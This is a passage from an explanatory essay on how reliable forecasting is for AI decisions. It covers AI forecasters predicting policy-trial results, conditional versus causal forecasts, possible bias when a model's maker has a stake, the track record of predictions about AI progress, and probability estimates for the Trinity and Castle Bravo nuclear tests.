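Some results could have leaked into a model's training data. Vivalt searched for earlier disclosures in places such as seminar abstracts and news stories, and excluded any paper where she found one. She also asked the models to say when they recalled a result, which they did for some of the excluded papers but none of those she kept. Astra still beat the average effect in the remaining papers after she removed nearly half of them, starting with those it had predicted best.

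The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models they did so between 75% and 83% of the time. Errors tended to be larger when the ranges were wider. An organisation could use this to choose which trials to fund, by testing the policies for which a model gives the widest ranges.

Models can still get a famous result backwards. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models on 40 policies whose effects researchers had already measured. In one case, a group of daycare centres began fining parents who collected their children late, and more parents then came late. The models got this right only 39% of the time, although the study is among the most widely cited in behavioural economics and was probably in their training data. Across all trials, the best model, GPT-5.2,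 was right 96% of the time and GPT-4.1 was right 68% of the time, so newer models may have largely overcome the problem. Surprising results were not harder in general. On questions where models chose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change, they were right 69% of the time about surprising results and 68% about unsurprising ones.

### Why a release is harder to predict than a trial

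Vivalt's results are the best evidence that AI systems can forecast causal effects. They probably apply to some of the questions an AI company faces, since at least seven of her 36 papers study AI tools, including AI tutors, an assistant for drafting patents and conversations meant to reduce loneliness. A company that wants to know how a new tutor would affect test scores could ask an AI forecaster, then run a small trial to check the forecast.

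The effects of releasing a frontier model may be harder to forecast than the results of these trials. Trials of tutoring or payments for healthy behaviour have many predecessors, and their effects are usually modest, so a model can do well by starting from the typical effect and adjusting it slightly. This method doesn't work for the first release of a new kind of AI system, because there are no earlier releases from which to estimate a typical effect.

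A trial also measures effects on its participants while the rest of the world carries on as before. Giving a few hundred pupils an AI tutor doesn't change any rival company's plans, but much of the effect of releasing a frontier model may come from how rivals, attackers and regulators respond. Vivalt found that models tended to do better with longer trial plans. These plans specify the treatment, participants and outcome, but no document could describe the circumstances of a frontier release as completely.

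Her sample also leaves out many effects that were hard to define or measure. Models extracted 14,103 questions from the plans of 39 papers, but only 1,459 passed her checks, mostly because the others had no clear match in the published results. The harms a board worries about would often be among the effects left out.

An error that is small in a trial can be large relative to the risk of a rare disaster. For an event with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). In the example with the rival, the risk after delay is 9% and the standard deviation is 28.6 percentage points, so an error of 0.053 standard deviations is 1.5 points. A forecast that accurate would be useful, since release adds 4 points to the risk. For the 0.3% risk of a human-caused epidemic, an error of 0.053 standard deviations would be 0.29 points, about as large as the whole risk.

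### Forecasts for people with a decision to make

FutureSearch already sells AI forecasts for "what if" questions. The user supplies a condition, and the system forecasts the outcome with and without it, according to the company's customer guide, *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*. The system makes both forecasts together and gives one written explanation for the pair.

Making the forecasts together can remove a lot of noise. Suppose the true difference between two options is 4 points, and random variation gives each forecast a standard deviation of 5 points. If the system makes the forecasts separately, their difference has a standard deviation of √2 × 5, or about 7 points, which would hide the effect. If making them together gives the errors a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation falls to 5 × √(2 × 0.1), or about 2.2 points. But a mistake in the shared explanation can affect both forecasts.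 FutureSearch tells users that if the two forecasts are nearly identical, the condition doesn't bear on the outcome, but it would be safer to conclude only that the system predicts little or no difference.

For choices that the user controls, FutureSearch offers a separate product called a decision forecast. FutureSearch instructs the AI forecaster to "imagine you are in the room with the decision maker", who will act soon and whom it can influence. The forecaster should therefore not treat the decision as evidence of some hidden shock. It should also count everything the decision causes, including other people's reactions, so a forecast of what follows a release would include a rival's response.

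FutureSearch says this works only if a specific person is deciding, that person supplies the relevant information, the decision is soon, and it is hard to reverse. A grant to a charity fits these conditions well. The company admits that it hasn't fixed the problem with its own example, the pause, which depends on a whole legislature. A model release meets only some of the conditions. The board can supply its test results and decide next week, but it can reverse its decision by ending a delay at any time or withdrawing a model that runs on its own servers. The board would get a clearer answer by asking about a delay of at least six months that it has promised not to shorten.

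There is little evidence that decision forecasts work. FutureSearch cites its AI forecaster's record, but that record comes from questions without an imposed decision. It judges the decision forecasts by their reasoning, which it considers as good as a great human forecaster's, and reports no test of their accuracy.

Another approach, which Astral Codex Ten describes, is to build a causal forecast from many conditional ones. The forecaster estimates the risk under each option in every combination of circumstances, then averages over how likely each combination is:

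P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) × P(z),

where z stands for one combination. This is how the example with the rival gave 13% for release. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, or 2,048 forecasts for two options. People would never do this, but an AI system charging $8 a forecast could do it for about $16,000. At least one company tries something similar, though no study shows how well it works.

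Besides leaving out an important factor, a forecaster can hold too many factors fixed. If a release would lead rivals to cut their safety testing, a forecaster who holds that testing fixed will miss the resulting harm. The list of fixed factors should contain only things the decision cannot change.

### What consistency checks can detect

Nobody can score a forecast for the option that a board rejects, but anyone can check whether it fits with the forecaster's other answers. Conditional forecasts must obey the rule

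P(Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) + P(not X) × P(Y | not X).

Claude Opus 5's figures for the pause imply a baseline of 0.015 × 62% + 0.985 × 8%, or about 8.8%. If the model had given a baseline of 5%, at least one of its answers would be wrong, because a weighted average of 62% and 8% can't be below 8%. A company could find this error in minutes, without waiting for an outcome.

But Claude's answers can pass this check without showing what a pause would do. In the example with the rival, the company is equally likely to release or delay, so the conditional forecasts of 17.2% and 4.8% average to the baseline of 11%, as do the causal forecasts of 13% and 9%. Both pairs pass the check, although the conditional pair implies that the decision has about three times as large an effect.

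Forcing forecasts to fit the rule could make them worse, because the rule applies to conditional forecasts and not to causal ones. In the example of the careful company, which usually releases only after clean test results, the correct causal forecasts are 15% after release and 8.5% after delay. They average to 11.75%, but the baseline is 10.35%. Software that adjusted the two forecasts to remove this mismatch would make them less accurate.

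Making forecasts more consistent can also make them less accurate on ordinary questions. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had an AI forecaster answer sets of related questions and checked whether the answers were consistent. For instance, it shouldn't give a candidate a better chance of winning by 5% of the vote than by 1%. They then trained a second model to read the reasoning behind all the answers and revise them together. This improved the Brier score by 9.3% and removed most of the inconsistencies. A language model without this training removed all of them but made the Brier score 4% worse. Yuan and colleagues didn't test conditional or causal questions.

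### Stories about AI policies

AI systems can also compare thousands of combinations of policies, far more than a panel of experts could consider. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) did this for three harms that AI might cause in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had suggested 31 actions against political manipulation, such as making news publishers disclose their use of AI. These can be combined in more than two billion ways.

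The simulation starts with short stories about the harm, set in the United States about five years ahead. A language model rewrites each story as if a given set of policies were in force. Another model rates how severe the harm is in each version and how many people it affects. A search program then looks for sets of policies that reduce these ratings, cost little and have public support.

Barnett and colleagues compared the second model's ratings with those of 109 people who read 18 of the stories. The correlations were 0.79 for severity and 0.71 for the number of people affected, so the model was fairly good at predicting how people would react to a story. However, nobody checked whether the policies would have the same effects in reality as in the stories. If the first model writes a story in which disclosure rules stop manipulation, but in reality they wouldn't, both the second model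 and human readers may still rate the harm as lower.

When the search was set to reduce only harm, it typically chose about 11 policies, which cut severity by 1.76 points on a five-point scale. When it gave harm, cost and public support equal weight, it usually chose just one, which cut severity by 1.28 points. One well-chosen policy may really achieve nearly three-quarters as much as 11, but it seems at least as likely that a model told to write about a policy tends to write a story in which the policy works.

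Barnett and colleagues state that they measure perceived harm reduction, and they offer the method as a way to find policies worth studying further. The method is reasonable for that purpose, but a government shouldn't use its scores to forecast what a policy would achieve.

### When the forecaster's maker has a stake

If OpenAI asks its own model whether OpenAI should release a product, outsiders will reasonably wonder whether the answer favours the company. No published test seems to have measured this kind of bias. The closest is a check by Barnett and colleagues, who mainly used OpenAI models but repeated some of their ratings with two Anthropic models. The Anthropic models gave lower scores overall, but their ratings of how much policies reduced harm did not differ significantly. That is mildly reassuring about ratings of stories, but none of the models was judging a decision by its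 maker.

Researchers could test for bias by describing a planned release to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, changing only the name of the company behind it. Suppose OpenAI's model gives a 10% risk when the company is OpenAI and 13% when it is Anthropic, while Anthropic's model gives 12% for both. The name would change one model's forecast by 3 points and the other's by none, which would suggest that at least one of them is biased, though it wouldn't show which. Researchers wouldn't have to wait for an outcome, because the experiment compares forecasts with one another.

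A company could also get a favourable forecast from an unbiased model by how it writes the prompt. In one of He's tests, the prompt falsely claimed that analysts agreed a policy had had no effect. On the questions with three possible answers, accuracy fell from 72% with a plain prompt to 34%, about the same as guessing. A briefing that says the safety team expects no added risk might have a similar influence. Decision forecasts are vulnerable to this because they rely on the decision-maker to supply the facts.

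The company could also ask repeatedly and report the answer it likes best. If a model's forecasts average 13% with a standard deviation of 3 points, the lowest of ten will typically be about 8.4%. To prevent this, the company could publish the question, the briefing and the number of runs in advance, and let an outsider repeat the forecast with a competitor's model. Using a competitor's model works less well for a question such as the pause on frontier training, because all the leading companies have a similar interest. Claude's 62% for the pause might look self-serving because Anthropic makes Claude, and only Claude's explanation shows that the number came from a correlation.

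### When everyone asks the same model

Ten people who consult the same model don't provide ten independent opinions. If n forecasts each have error variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of the average forecast's error is

σ² × (r + (1 − r) / n).

With ten independent forecasts, averaging removes 90% of the variance. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, it removes only 9%.

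Asking a model the same question again usually produces much the same mistake. When Vivalt repeated her requests to GPT-6 Astra, its forecasts changed by about 0.011 standard deviations on average, while their average error was 0.098. Taking a majority vote over ten answers raised accuracy on the surprising results only from 69% to 72%. Repetition helped somewhat more in Yuan and colleagues' study, where averaging ten runs improved the Brier score by 6.6%, perhaps because that system also searched for evidence and could find different things each time.

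Using models from different companies may not solve the problem either. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found an error that more capable models share, whichever company makes them. They showed models the early part of simulated epidemics, in which infections grew exponentially until a public-health measure later ended the growth, and asked for a range of forecasts. Capability had a correlation of −0.62 with accuracy in these cases, but +0.61 when the numbers grew linearly before they fell.

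The more capable models had detected the exponential growth and extended it further, so the top of their range was much too high. Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in real data on Covid, measles, house prices and hyperinflation, and it held within OpenAI's models and within Anthropic's. Telling the models what the numbers measured fixed the problem for Covid but not for hyperinflation. When forecasting prices in Brazil, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise them, but it still extended the trend and gave a median forecast about seven million times too high.

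Nobody told the models that a measure was coming, so these were not "what if" questions. They matter for AI decisions because AI use, spending on AI and the damage it causes could all grow exponentially until a government or a company steps in. A board might pick the wrong forecaster for such questions if it relies on the contests in which AI systems now rival professionals, because those contests consist largely of yes-or-no questions. On Freeciv questions about the distant future, more capable models did better when they only had to say whether a number would pass a threshold, but worse when they had to give a range for the number.

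Forecasts that agree may also share a source, as when GPT-4.5 copied market prices on ForecastBench. If traders in turn rely on AI forecasts, a board that consults both a market and a model may not be getting two independent forecasts.

A widely used model could bring about what it predicts. Suppose three AI companies each ask the same model whether a rival will launch within a month, and it estimates an 80% chance each time. All three cut their testing short to avoid coming last, and launch within the month. The forecast looks accurate, but all three might have waited if it had been 20%.

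## The record of forecasts about AI progress

Any estimate of the harm that AI might do next year includes a forecast, often unstated, of what AI will be able to do by then. Suppose a board thinks there is a 10% chance that models will be able to carry out a certain kind of cyber attack within a year. It puts the risk of a serious incident at 2% if they can and 0.2% if they can't, so the overall risk is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.2% = 0.38%. If the chance of the capability is really 50%, the risk is 1.1%, nearly three times as high, even though the board judged everything else correctly. The forecasters who expected no model to match top virologists before 2030 made this kind of error.

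### Benchmarks and the mathematics olympiad

In 2021, superforecasters badly underestimated how quickly language models would improve. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, describes a contest in which they predicted the best scores models would reach by June 2022 on two sets of hard questions. On MMLU, which covers academic and professional subjects, they expected the best score to rise from 44% to 57%, but it reached 68%. On MATH, which uses problems from high-school competitions, they expected about 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50%.

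Jacob Steinhardt, the machine-learning professor who ran the contest, had expected even slower progress on MATH, but he learned from the result. In mid-2022 he forecast both scores for July 2023, and the outcomes fell fairly close to the middle of his predictions, at the 41st and 66th percentiles.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters later in 2022. When the Forecasting Research Institute assessed the forecasts' accuracy in 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

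| Achievement | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these are the chances each group gave AI of doing at least as well as it did, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 50%, because results should beat the forecaster's median half the time. On four unrelated questions, such a forecaster would have about a 4% chance of averaging as low as the experts did, and about a 0.1% chance of averaging as low as the superforecasters did. Both groups therefore seem to have been too cautious, the superforecasters much more so. But the four questions are closely related, which makes this evidence much weaker.

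### Coding scores and the length of tasks

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from late 2025 in which respondents forecast the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the 2030 forecast about five years early.

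The jump in ability may be smaller than the jump in the score. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, covering three different problems in total, while GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, a score of 33% is compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 62%. The experts' forecast for 2026 was still too low, because the question resolves on the recorded score.

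*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 about METR's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. When the survey opened, the best horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3.1 hours, so nearly all the growth that the experts expected by December had already happened.

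The panel's forecasts imply that progress will slow sharply after 2026. Going from a 1.5-hour horizon in April 2026 to 3.4 hours in December requires a doubling about every seven months. But the median expert gave only a 50% chance of an eight-hour horizon by the end of 2030, which requires a doubling only every 39 months after 2026. The superforecasters' median date for eight hours was 2028, which implies a doubling every 20 months. The trend may well slow down, and the medians for the two dates may come from different people. Still, relying on the panel's 2030 forecast means assuming progress several times slower than in its 2026 forecast.

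The panel may also have underestimated AI forecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that in February the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human baseline on ForecastBench by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030. In July, the institute announced that AI had likely reached parity.

### A Millennium Prize problem in 2026

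In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution to each of seven famous problems. By 2026 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture (Hindustan Times, *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, 2026). In August and September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to solve one of the problems, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave this a 60% chance.

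A 60% chance spread evenly over 15 years is about 6% a year (1 − 0.4^(1/15)). The historical rate of one solution in 26 years gives about 4%. Both are close to the 5% that top human and AI forecasters gave, according to Astral Codex Ten, when asked in the summer of 2026 whether AI would solve a Millennium problem that year.

Claims of solutions began in September.

| Announced | Claim | State of checking |
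|---|---|---|
| 8 September | An OpenAI model proves that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down when a smooth force acts on the fluid | A computer has checked a formal proof, which differs from the written one |
| 26 October | An OpenAI model proves that Yang–Mills theory, used in particle physics, is mathematically sound | Five physicists accepted it on 10 November, but half of the prize problem remains open |
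| 20 November | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proves the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers | Independent specialists certified the formal proof on 21 November |
| 20 November | Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, using AI, prove that fluids can break down without any outside force | No outside check when announced |

All of these claims rely on Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show why a Lean proof may not support the written proof published with it. They gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement about x³ − x² − x + 1 with a faulty proof that factorised it as (x − 1)(x + 1)². They asked for the same argument in Lean, but Astra used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the computer accepted the Lean proof even though the written one was wrong.

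Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes. In one place, the paper claims a bound that needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version proves a weaker bound that needs five. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem. For the forecast, whether the code solves the problem matters more than whether the paper gives the same argument.

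The Riemann proof has had the strongest outside checks. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), specialists confirmed that the statement at the top of the code is the original hypothesis and that the proof adds no unproven assumptions. Several independent programs then checked the proof, and Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks without finding an error. James Maynard, a leading number theorist, told reporters he was 98 or 99% sure the proof was correct, although nobody yet fully understands its 17 million lines.

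The forecast therefore failed if a proof that experts accept as correct counts as a solution, but not if the question required the Clay prize, which the institute doesn't consider awarding for at least two years. A stricter judge might also object that Alpöge steered the work on the Riemann hypothesis, but OpenAI says its system found the Navier–Stokes proof on its own.

OpenAI's own staff were surprised too. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the company had its model attempt all six open Millennium Prize problems on 1 September. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher. The model's training had begun only in late August, so nobody forecasting in early summer could have tested it.

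If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 5% chance, that alone is weak evidence against the forecaster, since about one in twenty such events should happen. But the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.9025, and it adds to a record of errors that already tend to be in one direction.

### Forecasts that were about right or too high

People who follow AI closely have done better on some questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, recruited mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts. Most had some experience in AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

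| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
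| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and the one for SWE-bench Verified was too high. During the survey, OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and made forecasting much easier for respondents who knew about it. The respondents were worse at predicting AI's effects on the world. They greatly underestimated revenue, overestimated public concern, and gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did.

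The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors published in April 2025, predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. When they compared its quantitative predictions for that year with events, they found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, though they later revised this figure upward. At 65%, a year of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months. That is still very fast, because the scenario describes AI taking over AI research within about two years.

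On Metaculus, the median date for "weakly general AI", a single system that passes several named tests, moved later between 2025 and 2026. The median can move later even when progress is as fast as forecasters expected. If a forecaster thinks the event has a 20% chance of happening each year, the median date is always about three years away, so it moves a year later every year the event doesn't happen.

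Forecasters have been overestimating progress for longer in some parts of AI than in others. According to Planned Obsolescence, experts surveyed in 2016 overestimated how fast AI would improve at games and robotics, and underestimated how fast it would improve at language and programming. Past underestimates of chatbots may therefore be a poor guide to how accurate forecasts about robots will be.

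### Why so many forecasts were too low

Base rates can mislead when something grows exponentially. A quantity that doubles every six months might rise from 1 to 4 in a year. Someone who expects the same increase the next year will forecast 7, but it will reach 16. In the 2022 tournament, a simple algorithm that extended recent trends did better than the individual forecasters. But so did an algorithm that always predicted no change, because many of the questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly.

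Extending an exponential trend doesn't always produce an accurate forecast either. Many respondents to the AI Digest survey expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct figure for the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, would have given $19.2 billion, but revenue actually grew 4.8-fold. For the Millennium problems, there was no trend to extend. The historical record showed how often people had solved them, but the question was about AI.

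Forecasters may also have learned from short-term questions to expect little change. Sempere notes in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that someone who predicts no change will look skilled until the change comes. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance each year, there is a 67% chance that it won't happen in 20 years. If it doesn't, a forecaster who always says 0% will score better than one who correctly says 2%.

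The tournament's climate questions help test this explanation. Superforecasters expected renewable hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters predicted less change than experts in both fields, so they were more accurate about climate technology and less accurate about AI. A habit of expecting little change would explain this difference between the groups, but it can't explain why the experts, who overestimated progress in climate technology, underestimated it in AI.

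Some of the experts consulted by Astral Codex Ten suspect the misses are one large error. AI's abilities tend to improve together, because a better model is usually better at coding, mathematics and biology alike. Suppose forecasters gave each of ten AI milestones a 10% chance, and all ten happened. They may be sound forecasters, whose 10% forecasts come true 10% of the time, or biased ones, for whom the figure is 40%.

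| | Chance of all ten if forecasters are sound | Chance of all ten if they are biased | Evidence for bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestones are independent | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 9,500 | About 1 million to 1 |
| One shared cause produces all ten | 1 in 10 | 4 in 10 | 4 to 1 |

Someone who starts with no opinion should be practically certain of bias after ten independent misses, but only 80% sure after ten that share a cause. This is true even if the correlation is imperfect. If the shared cause made each milestone only 80% likely, all ten would happen less often whether or not the forecasts were biased, but the evidence would still favor bias by 4 to 1.

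The same correction applies to the four AI results in the tournament. If one cause moved all four together, a calibrated forecaster's chance of averaging as low as the experts rises from 4% to about 25%, and the chance of averaging as low as the superforecasters rises from 0.1% to about 10%.

A single shared error explains the misses within one survey well, but it is a weaker explanation for misses in 2021, 2022, 2025 and 2026. Each time, forecasters could take into account how capable AI had already become, so only a new surprise could make them wrong again. If those four occasions were independent, the evidence would favor bias by 256 to 1 (4⁴). They aren't fully independent, because growing investment in AI may have contributed to all of them. Any list of famous misses also leaves out forecasts like the one for FrontierMath. The most likely explanation is that general forecasters tend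 to underestimate AI progress, and that people who study the field closely do so less. There are too few independent surprises to estimate by how much.

AI systems that make forecasts seem to have the same problem, and instructions don't easily correct it. Astral Codex Ten asked experts at the Forecasting Research Institute about telling a system to adopt the views of people who expect very fast AI progress. The experts said this doesn't work, because the system raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what fast progress would imply.

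### Short-term accuracy and long-term risk

The median superforecaster in the tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. The organisers hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose views about long-term risk to trust. But the correlations between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero, and the most accurate forecasters leaned towards neither side.

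This is a weak test, because the accuracy scores covered all 38 questions, including those on energy and weapons, so someone could misjudge AI badly and still score well. Superforecasters and experts had nearly the same overall accuracy despite their different records on AI. Even accurate AI forecasts might not settle the argument, since two people can agree about what AI will be able to do in 2030 and disagree about whether anyone will be able to control it. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

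Evidence about very long-range forecasts is scarce in every field. Tetlock, quoted by Sempere, wrote in 2015 that there was no evidence that anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious. In his earlier research, experts' accuracy fell towards chance at about five years. A 2023 study found a more encouraging Brier score of 0.07 for experts who had forecast slow-moving features of world politics 25 years ahead, though a good score is easy to get when change is rare. If only 7.5% of the events happened, someone who said 7.5% every time would also have scored 0.07. The result also may not apply to AI, which changes quickly.

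Sempere also cites the writer Dan Luu, who reviewed old predictions and found that people who applied one big idea to everything did badly, even when the idea was right. The more accurate forecasters knew their subject in detail and learned from their mistakes, as Steinhardt did after his contest. This is a reason to be cautious about replacing base rates with a single theory, such as the idea that AI will keep improving as companies use more computing power.

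### Waiting for a forecast to reach a threshold

If a safeguard takes 18 months to put in place, a government might decide to start preparing it once forecasters expect a dangerous capability within 18 months. This rule fails when AI reaches the capability sooner than forecasters expected, as it did on the virology test.

The government should not time its preparations by the median forecast date, because even if forecasters are unbiased, there is a 50% chance that the capability arrives earlier. It should instead compare the cost of preparing too early with the expected cost of being late. If early preparation wastes $50 million and being caught without the safeguard costs $1 billion, the government should start as soon as the chance of the capability arriving within 18 months exceeds 5%.

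Forecasters' bias matters a great deal at such low probabilities. If they give the capability a 3% chance, the government should wait under the rule. But if events they give a 3% chance happen 10% of the time, it should start now. There have been too few independent AI surprises to calculate the right correction, so a government should check whether its decision would change under a plausible range of corrections. If it would, starting now is usually safer when the safeguard costs much less than the harm.

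Governments and companies can act on test results instead of forecasts, but a trigger set just below the danger level may give no warning. On LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), the best score rose from one problem in 15 to five in 15 with a single new release. A government that planned to act when a model solved three would have been warned only when the score had already reached five. Test results are a good trigger for safeguards that a company can switch on in days, such as limiting who can use a model. A new law or a system for screening DNA orders takes too long to put in place, so work on it has to begin while most forecasters still think the capability is some way off.

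This will sometimes mean acting too early. If a government had adopted *AI 2027*'s timetable when the scenario came out in April 2025, and events had continued at 65% of its pace, the government would have been ready about six months too soon for the progress the scenario predicted over the following year. In the example, that error costs at most $50 million, one-twentieth of the cost of being late.

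## Probability estimates for technologies never tried before

Forecasters who misjudged AI progress can compare their forecasts with what happened and adjust. But the physicists who prepared the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, had no earlier one to learn from. In 1942, Edward Teller had warned that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough for its nitrogen to start fusing, and that the fusion might spread through the whole atmosphere.

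### Could a bomb ignite the air?

Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, met Arthur Compton, an expert on how very hot gases cool, to discuss the danger that an atomic bomb would ignite the air. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, recount that both wanted more experiments to confirm that it would not. Hans Bethe, who headed the laboratory's theory division, estimated that the bomb would produce too little heat and pressure to ignite the air. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists could not strictly rule out ignition when they went ahead with the test.

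In a secret 1946 report, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin compared how fast fusion would add energy to hot air with how fast the air would lose it.

1. Two nitrogen nuclei fuse and break up again, typically into a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus, which fly apart with a lot of energy.
2. These fragments hit other nuclei and heat them, which could make more nitrogen fuse.
3. Some of the energy passes to electrons, which radiate it as X-rays. Air is transparent to X-rays, so this energy escapes.
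4. The burning can spread only if, at some temperature, fusion produces energy faster than the electrons radiate it.

They found no such temperature. Where they had no measurements, they assumed the worst, for instance that nitrogen nuclei might react whenever they touched. The ratio of energy lost to energy produced, which they called the safety factor, shrank as the air got hotter, but only bombs far larger than those then under consideration could heat the air that much. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured the reaction and found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed, so the true safety factor was higher.

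The report contains no numerical probability. Its conclusion is that nobody could reasonably expect the reaction to spread. But Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that the three also mentioned a "distant probability" that the air would burn in some more complicated way, and that they called for further work.

### Where "three in a million" comes from

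The famous figure of three in a million comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. She reported that he would have stopped the test if the chance of destroying the world had been greater than that, and that the calculated chance was slightly less.

Kent can't see how any meaningful calculation could have produced this figure. In 2000 he asked Bethe about it through an intermediary. Bethe suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head", and thought it "far, far too large". Kent believes Compton did give Buck the figure, because he apparently never corrected her. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* is more doubtful, noting that many of the quotations in Buck's interview repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Horgan's retelling, in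 *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

Bethe's public statements grew firmer. Bethe (1946) called the public's concern about chain reactions in air and water "very well taken", and Time reports that he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". Decades later, according to Nautilus, he wrote that it was "not a matter of probabilities" but impossible. The Oak Ridge measurements justified some of that extra confidence.

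Compton's number is easier to make sense of as a limit on acceptable risk. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million would have meant about 6,900 expected deaths from one test. Compton may have thought this was acceptable if it meant getting the bomb before Germany did, but the people at risk had no say in the decision.

### The reaction left out of Castle Bravo

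On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected a yield of four to eight megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation*, an early account of the test, says the explosion was too large for the instruments to record its full effects.

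The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers were leading experts in a mature science and knew that a mistake could kill people, but they counted on lithium-6 and neglected the contribution of lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) classes this as a failure of the model, because the designers understood the underlying physics but applied it too narrowly.

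The physicists who studied whether the air could ignite exaggerated each danger they knew of, which guarded against errors in the numbers they used. This method would not have guarded against a reaction they had left out, as they conceded in their remark about a more complicated kind of burning.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues argue that when an expert calculates the probability of a catastrophe, the result is only the probability *if the argument is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. The overall probability is

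P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

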